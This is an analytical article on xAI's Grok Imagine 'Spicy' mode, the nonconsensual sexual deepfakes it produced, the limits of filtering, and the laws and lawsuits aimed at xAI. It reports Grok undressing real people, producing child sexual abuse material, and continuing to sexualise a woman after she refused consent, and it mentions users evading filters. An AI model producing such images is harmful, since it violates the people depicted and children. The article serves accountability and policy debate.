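SpaceX's stock-market filing gives a firmer number for volume. According to Herald Business, the filing says xAI's models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, but does not mention how much of this was adult content. At that rate, the 4.6 million images that Grok put on X during the 11 days around New Year would be little more than 0.1% of what xAI's models made in that time. Nearly all the research on Grok's sexual images therefore covers a small, public part of its output.

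Sexual content may attract people without keeping them. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures in IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. But xAI restricted free image generation over the same months, so people may have lost interest, or they may still have wanted something they could no longer get for free. Downloads also count only new installations, so they don't show whether existing users stayed.

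### The case against a spicy setting

Clare McGlynn's charge that the bias against women was "by design" is easier to defend as a claim about xAI's choices than about its motives. Google had banned sexual content eight months before Spicy mode launched, and Midjourney had done so even earlier. xAI could see how other companies avoided the problem, but it released a menu option that undressed women more than men.

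RAINN, which runs the US National Sexual Assault Hotline, warned that the spicy setting would lead to sexual abuse. It argues that relaxing limits to allow provocative material also makes abuse easier, even if the company's rules still forbid abuse. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's engineers used training data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. In Futurism's *Grok's Populi*, Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said that a model that allows nudity is harder to police than one with a hard ban, and needs very strong measures to keep children out of the results.

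The preset also makes abuse easier. Spicy mode let a person request a nude picture of a colleague without putting that intention into words. By offering a button for it, the company also suggests that the result is acceptable, which may matter to someone who is curious but would never look for a nudification site.

### Whether abusers would use other tools

Defenders of permissive rules can reply that restricting Grok achieves little, because anyone determined to make such images has other tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 nonconsensual sexual images and videos in 3,661 threads collected from an adult-requests board on the anonymous forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March 2026. An automated detector attributed about 43% of the images to Stable Diffusion and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, open-weight models that xAI's rules would not affect.

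Closing one outlet can also move the activity elsewhere. Ding and colleagues write that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site. They map 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, from training data to payment processors, and argue that if apps are removed one at a time, others will keep replacing them.

But the 4chan study also contains evidence that users can't easily switch from Grok to other tools. The board exists because many people ask others to make the images for them, and a small group of producers makes much of what is posted. If the alternatives were as easy as Grok, fewer people would need to ask. Running Wan at home takes a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which many users don't have. Commercial nudification sites are much easier, needing only a photo and a click, but the user still has to find one and usually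 pay.

The winter surge is stronger evidence. Nudification apps had existed for years when Grok's output on X rose about 14-fold within days. Most of those requests probably came from people joining in rather than from established users of other tools. Genevieve Oh counted roughly 160,000 suggestive or undressed images in one day, while the 4chan board averaged about 590 items a day. The comparison is loose because the 4chan material was explicit and much of Grok's was not, but it gives an idea of how much a mainstream platform can add.

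The reply therefore holds for committed abusers but is weak for casual ones. It would be more convincing if someone had tracked Grok users after the January limits and found them making the same pictures elsewhere.

### Allowing nudity while excluding real people

A generator that followed Musk's rule would have to detect whether a picture is sexual, whether the person looks adult and whether the person is real. Software can detect sexual content fairly well from the picture alone. Detecting whether the person is real is harder, because nothing in a realistic face shows whether it belongs to anyone.

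Famous people are the easier case because a filter can look for their names in the request and compare faces in the result with a list, but even these checks are unreliable. Cui and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a fixed set of faces could tell celebrities from other people only 68% of the time. Their own system, in which one AI model checked another's answer, was right on 88% of 100 test images. A single model had too often mistaken ordinary people for celebrities, the same kind of error CineMake.ai complained about.

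No such list exists for private people, and making one would require a face database of almost everyone, which would itself be a serious invasion of privacy. Private people are also a large share of the victims. Non-celebrities accounted for 55.8% of the 4chan material, even though anyone with more than 10,000 followers counted as a celebrity. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work and describe a shift towards ordinary people. Some of that difference must come from the choice of site, because MrDeepFakes, the focus of much earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets.

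A company can still protect most private people without recognising them, because the user usually has to supply a photo. The company can treat every uploaded photo as showing a real person and block the software from sexualising it. Grok Imagine had a rule like this for Spicy mode in August 2025, but xAI failed to apply the same principle when it put image editing on X. Such a rule would also prevent adults from making nude images of themselves from their own photos, unless the company verified consent, as Sora's characters feature was meant to do.

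With that rule and a good celebrity filter, a generator could allow nudity and exclude most real people. But at xAI's scale, even a small error rate would produce many victims. If 1% of its 2 billion monthly videos were attempts to sexualise a real person, and its filters missed 0.5% of those attempts, about the failure rate in OpenAI's test, 100,000 such videos would get through each month.

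## Deepfake law and the cases against xAI

Legal responsibility for a video that gets past xAI's filters depends on whether the law targets publishing it, making it, or supplying the tool. When Spicy mode launched in August 2025, the main US and British deepfake laws in force dealt with publishing. The rules on making images and supplying tools took effect in 2026, after the flood of edited photos on X.

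### Publishing an image

The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers AI-made images if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that publishing it caused harm or was meant to, that the person had not willingly exposed in public what it shows, and that it is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

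The definition of "intimate" is narrow. It includes genitals, a woman's bare nipples and sexually explicit conduct, so it would cover a topless video of Taylor Swift but not most of the bikini edits on X.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This helps people whose pictures are circulating on X, but only once they have found the pictures. The Act doesn't require xAI to change its generator.

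### Making an image

In June 2025, the UK Parliament made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act. The offence took effect only on 6 February 2026, about a month after the surge on X. It applies in England and Wales and covers images that the creator never shows to anyone. Prosecutors must prove that the person made the image intentionally and did not reasonably believe that the subject had consented.

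A companion offence covers asking for such an image, which avoids some of the argument about whether the user or the software "created" it. The British definition is wider than the American one. It can include breasts or genitals covered only by underwear, so it may apply to some of the lingerie edits.

### Supplying the tool

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* (HF 1606) bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it was that person's. The law exempts software that requires substantial skill from its user, which protects conventional photo editors.

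The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. Its wording fits an uploaded photo of a classmate better than a celebrity video generated from text, which has no obvious "original unaltered image". xAI could argue that a still picture generated by Grok doesn't count as one.

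The EU ban on nudification tools is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act and is the subject of ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents the member governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

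It covers AI systems that produce CSAM, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexually explicit activity without their consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three prohibited acts, which apply to images, video and audio:

- putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- putting a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it;
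- using a system, as a deployer, for the purpose of making it.

A general image generator with weak safeguards can therefore fall under the ban, even if its maker never intended it for nudification. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this depends on whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen such images and whether inadequate safeguards let users reproduce them. A single bad output would probably not be enough, but a company would have a much harder time defending its product if ordinary users could repeatedly get the same result. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's outright bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

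The regulation does not prescribe a particular filter. Its introductory text mentions filtering training data, training models to refuse, and checking both prompts and outputs, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. It is still unclear how effective these measures must be. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament say Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper enforcement framework.

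In December 2025, the British government announced a plan to ban nudification tools. Ministers described a ban on apps designed for nudification, which might not cover a general-purpose generator such as Grok Imagine.

### One private video under four laws

Suppose a user asks Grok Imagine for a picture of a famous singer, chooses the Spicy preset, gets a topless video and never shows it to anyone.

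| Law | Who is liable in August 2025? | Who is liable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Probably no one | Probably no one |
| UK creation offence | No one, as it is not yet in force | The user, if they intended to make a nude video |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | No one, as it does not exist | Possibly xAI, but a court has put the law on hold |
| EU nudification ban | No one, as it does not exist | xAI, if its safeguards are inadequate |

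The American answer stays the same because the user has not published anything. Minnesota's lawyers, defending the state's law, have argued that Grok Imagine disseminates an image as soon as it delivers it to the user. A federal prosecutor could make a similar argument, but would still have to prove that xAI *knowingly* published this video, even though its software made and delivered it automatically.

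Under the British law, the preset complicates the question of intent. Someone who picked "Spicy" expecting a flirtatious dance could say they never meant to make a nude video, though this defence would be much less plausible after repeated use. The EU ban does not cover private users, because the AI Act does not treat a person using a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer.

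The singer may have had claims under older civil law in 2025, such as misuse of her likeness, but she would first have had to learn that the video existed. Any law that relies on victims to complain about private images has this problem. Minnesota and the EU partly avoid it because a regulator can test the tool without finding a particular victim.

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before HF 1606 took effect. It says the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people, but argues that this law goes too far.

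xAI's argument depends partly on whether the court applies *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. US courts usually apply this test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. xAI says HF 1606 fails the test because Minnesota could rely on existing laws against sharing deepfakes. It also objects that the law covers pictures without real nudity, makes no exception for consenting adults or political satire, and holds a company liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the rule. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

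The state answers that it is regulating a tool. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that any expression belongs to the users, and that the law merely bans a feature xAI admits it can switch off. It cites a ruling that compared trafficking in tools for breaking copyright locks to selling lock picks. If the court agrees, the law would have to pass only *intermediate scrutiny*, and Minnesota would not need to show that it had picked the least restrictive option.

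The state also says xAI can't defend its users' rights, because it bans and sues those users for the conduct at issue. The state cites xAI's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests. These figures give both sides some support, since they suggest that xAI detects a lot of abuse but that its safeguards and the threat of prosecution haven't prevented it.

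The weakest part of Minnesota's case is its claim that the law has nothing to do with content. Whether the same software is legal depends on whether it adds or removes clothing, which can only be determined by looking at the picture. The state also reads the law broadly, saying the ban covers edits that show a fully dressed person in a Speedo. That reading would cover many of the bikini edits, but also more harmless images. The state's lawyers say parody is exempt because the ban covers only images realistic enough to believe, but a realistic image of a shirtless politician can still be satire.

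Minnesota's stronger argument is that xAI asks for too much by seeking to strike down the whole law. To succeed, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. xAI has offered examples of harmless pictures but, according to the state, no estimate of how common they are. A court could also protect satire or consenting adults without striking down the rest of the law.

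The rulings so far concern whether to suspend the law during the case. On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Frank's remark that a company which truly feared such harm would have acted more quickly. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that Frank then refused to block the law during xAI's appeal.

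On 2 October, the 8th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted xAI's request and put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This significant win for xAI is temporary and does not settle whether HF 1606 is constitutional.

### The Virginia and Oregon suits

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, mainly over what the companies had told consumers, so the states do not need a new law on nudification. Both had earlier joined a group of 35 attorneys general who, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, asked xAI to remove existing images, act against the users who made them and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content.

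Oregon accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield suggests this was a choice, saying that the missing safety measures were "considered a feature, not a bug" and that the companies advertised them as "spicy mode". According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Oregon and Virginia both argue that the companies disregarded safety when they built and released Grok.

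Spicy mode helps the states show that xAI designed Grok to make sexual content, but it is weak evidence of deception because the menu label "Spicy" makes it fairly clear that the product makes racy videos. The states have a better deception argument about the safeguards, since a customer could know that Grok made adult content and still believe xAI's assurances that it would not undress real people or children.

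*Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia is suing under its Consumer Protection Act for up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted one for each of a million misled Virginians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, but if it counted only a few dozen misleading statements, the maximum would be less than $100,000. Oregon is also asking for "significant new protections", which could matter more to the public than a fine.

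xAI's usual defence is that it has strong safeguards and that some users deliberately evade them. In its Minnesota appeal, it said Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It had already acted on this view in mid-July, when it sued a Grok user over sexualised deepfakes. MPR News reports that xAI has begun suing users whom it accuses of getting around its technical blocks.

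Such suits may be justified, since someone who works to defeat a filter bears much of the blame for the result. But they don't address the states' complaint about how easily the filter fails, and they do little to help xAI in the original Swift case, in which a reporter used an ordinary menu option and didn't evade any filter. Under the EU test, they could even hurt xAI by showing that it could foresee the abuse.

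### Baltimore, private suits and Section 230

Baltimore sued xAI on 24 March 2026, also under consumer-protection law. The city says xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026). It is seeking penalties for each violation, restitution, and an order that xAI stop the practices and give up the profits from them (City of Baltimore, 2026).

Victims have brought their own cases. A proposed class action filed in California on 23 January accuses xAI of knowingly profiting from humiliating sexual images, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports. In another case, five children say people used Grok Imagine to turn their photographs into CSAM. Two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of Parliament has sued over fake sexual images of her.

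Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI after Grok allegedly kept making sexual images of her after she told it she did not consent. xAI sued her in return for $75,000, according to KTVZ, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Tarrant County, Texas. Even if that argument holds against users, it may not work against the many victims who never accepted xAI's terms.

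Section 230, a US law from 1996, could be a larger obstacle for these plaintiffs. It protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. X can usually rely on this protection when a user uploads a deepfake made elsewhere, but it does not cover content that the company helped to create, even "in part".

xAI could say that the user supplied the photo and the idea, and that Grok was a neutral tool like a word processor. The comparison is poor, because a word processor does not write the letter. The user who asks for a nude picture gives Grok a sentence, and xAI's model produces the body. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 might not protect material that AI generates, though a remark at a hearing is not a ruling.

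xAI would find it especially hard to defend spicy mode under Section 230, because it supplied the preset as well as the model. It has a somewhat better argument when a user types a request for nudity. The consumer-protection suits may avoid much of the Section 230 dispute because they concern xAI's own promises about safety. HF 1606 leaves Section 230 unchanged, so xAI could also raise that defense against claims under HF 1606.

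### Investigations abroad and SpaceX's legal costs

Foreign regulators have more direct powers over how X and Grok operate:

- **European Commission:** It opened an investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. This is separate from the new nudification ban, which the Commission could not apply to conduct before December.
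- **Ofcom:** The British communications regulator opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
- **France:** Paris prosecutors widened an existing criminal investigation of X to include Grok's sexual deepfakes. They searched the company's Paris office in February 2026.
- **Canada:** The privacy commissioner expanded an investigation of X that had begun in February 2025. It now also examines Grok's use of people's images in deepfakes.

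Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, then restored access within weeks after receiving assurances about safeguards.

SpaceX had to disclose these risks to investors when it prepared to go public. Its May 2026 filing listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk, and the company set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which cites Wired's report on the filing. The sum also covers other claims, so it isn't an estimate of what Grok's deepfakes will cost. Under US accounting rules, a company generally sets money aside for a legal loss only when it considers the loss probable and can estimate it.

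The filing also warns that SpaceX "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. That warning is fair for customers who build their own products on its models, but less convincing for Grok Imagine, which runs on the company's own servers. xAI has also said in the Minnesota case that it can selectively turn off Grok Imagine's image-editing features.
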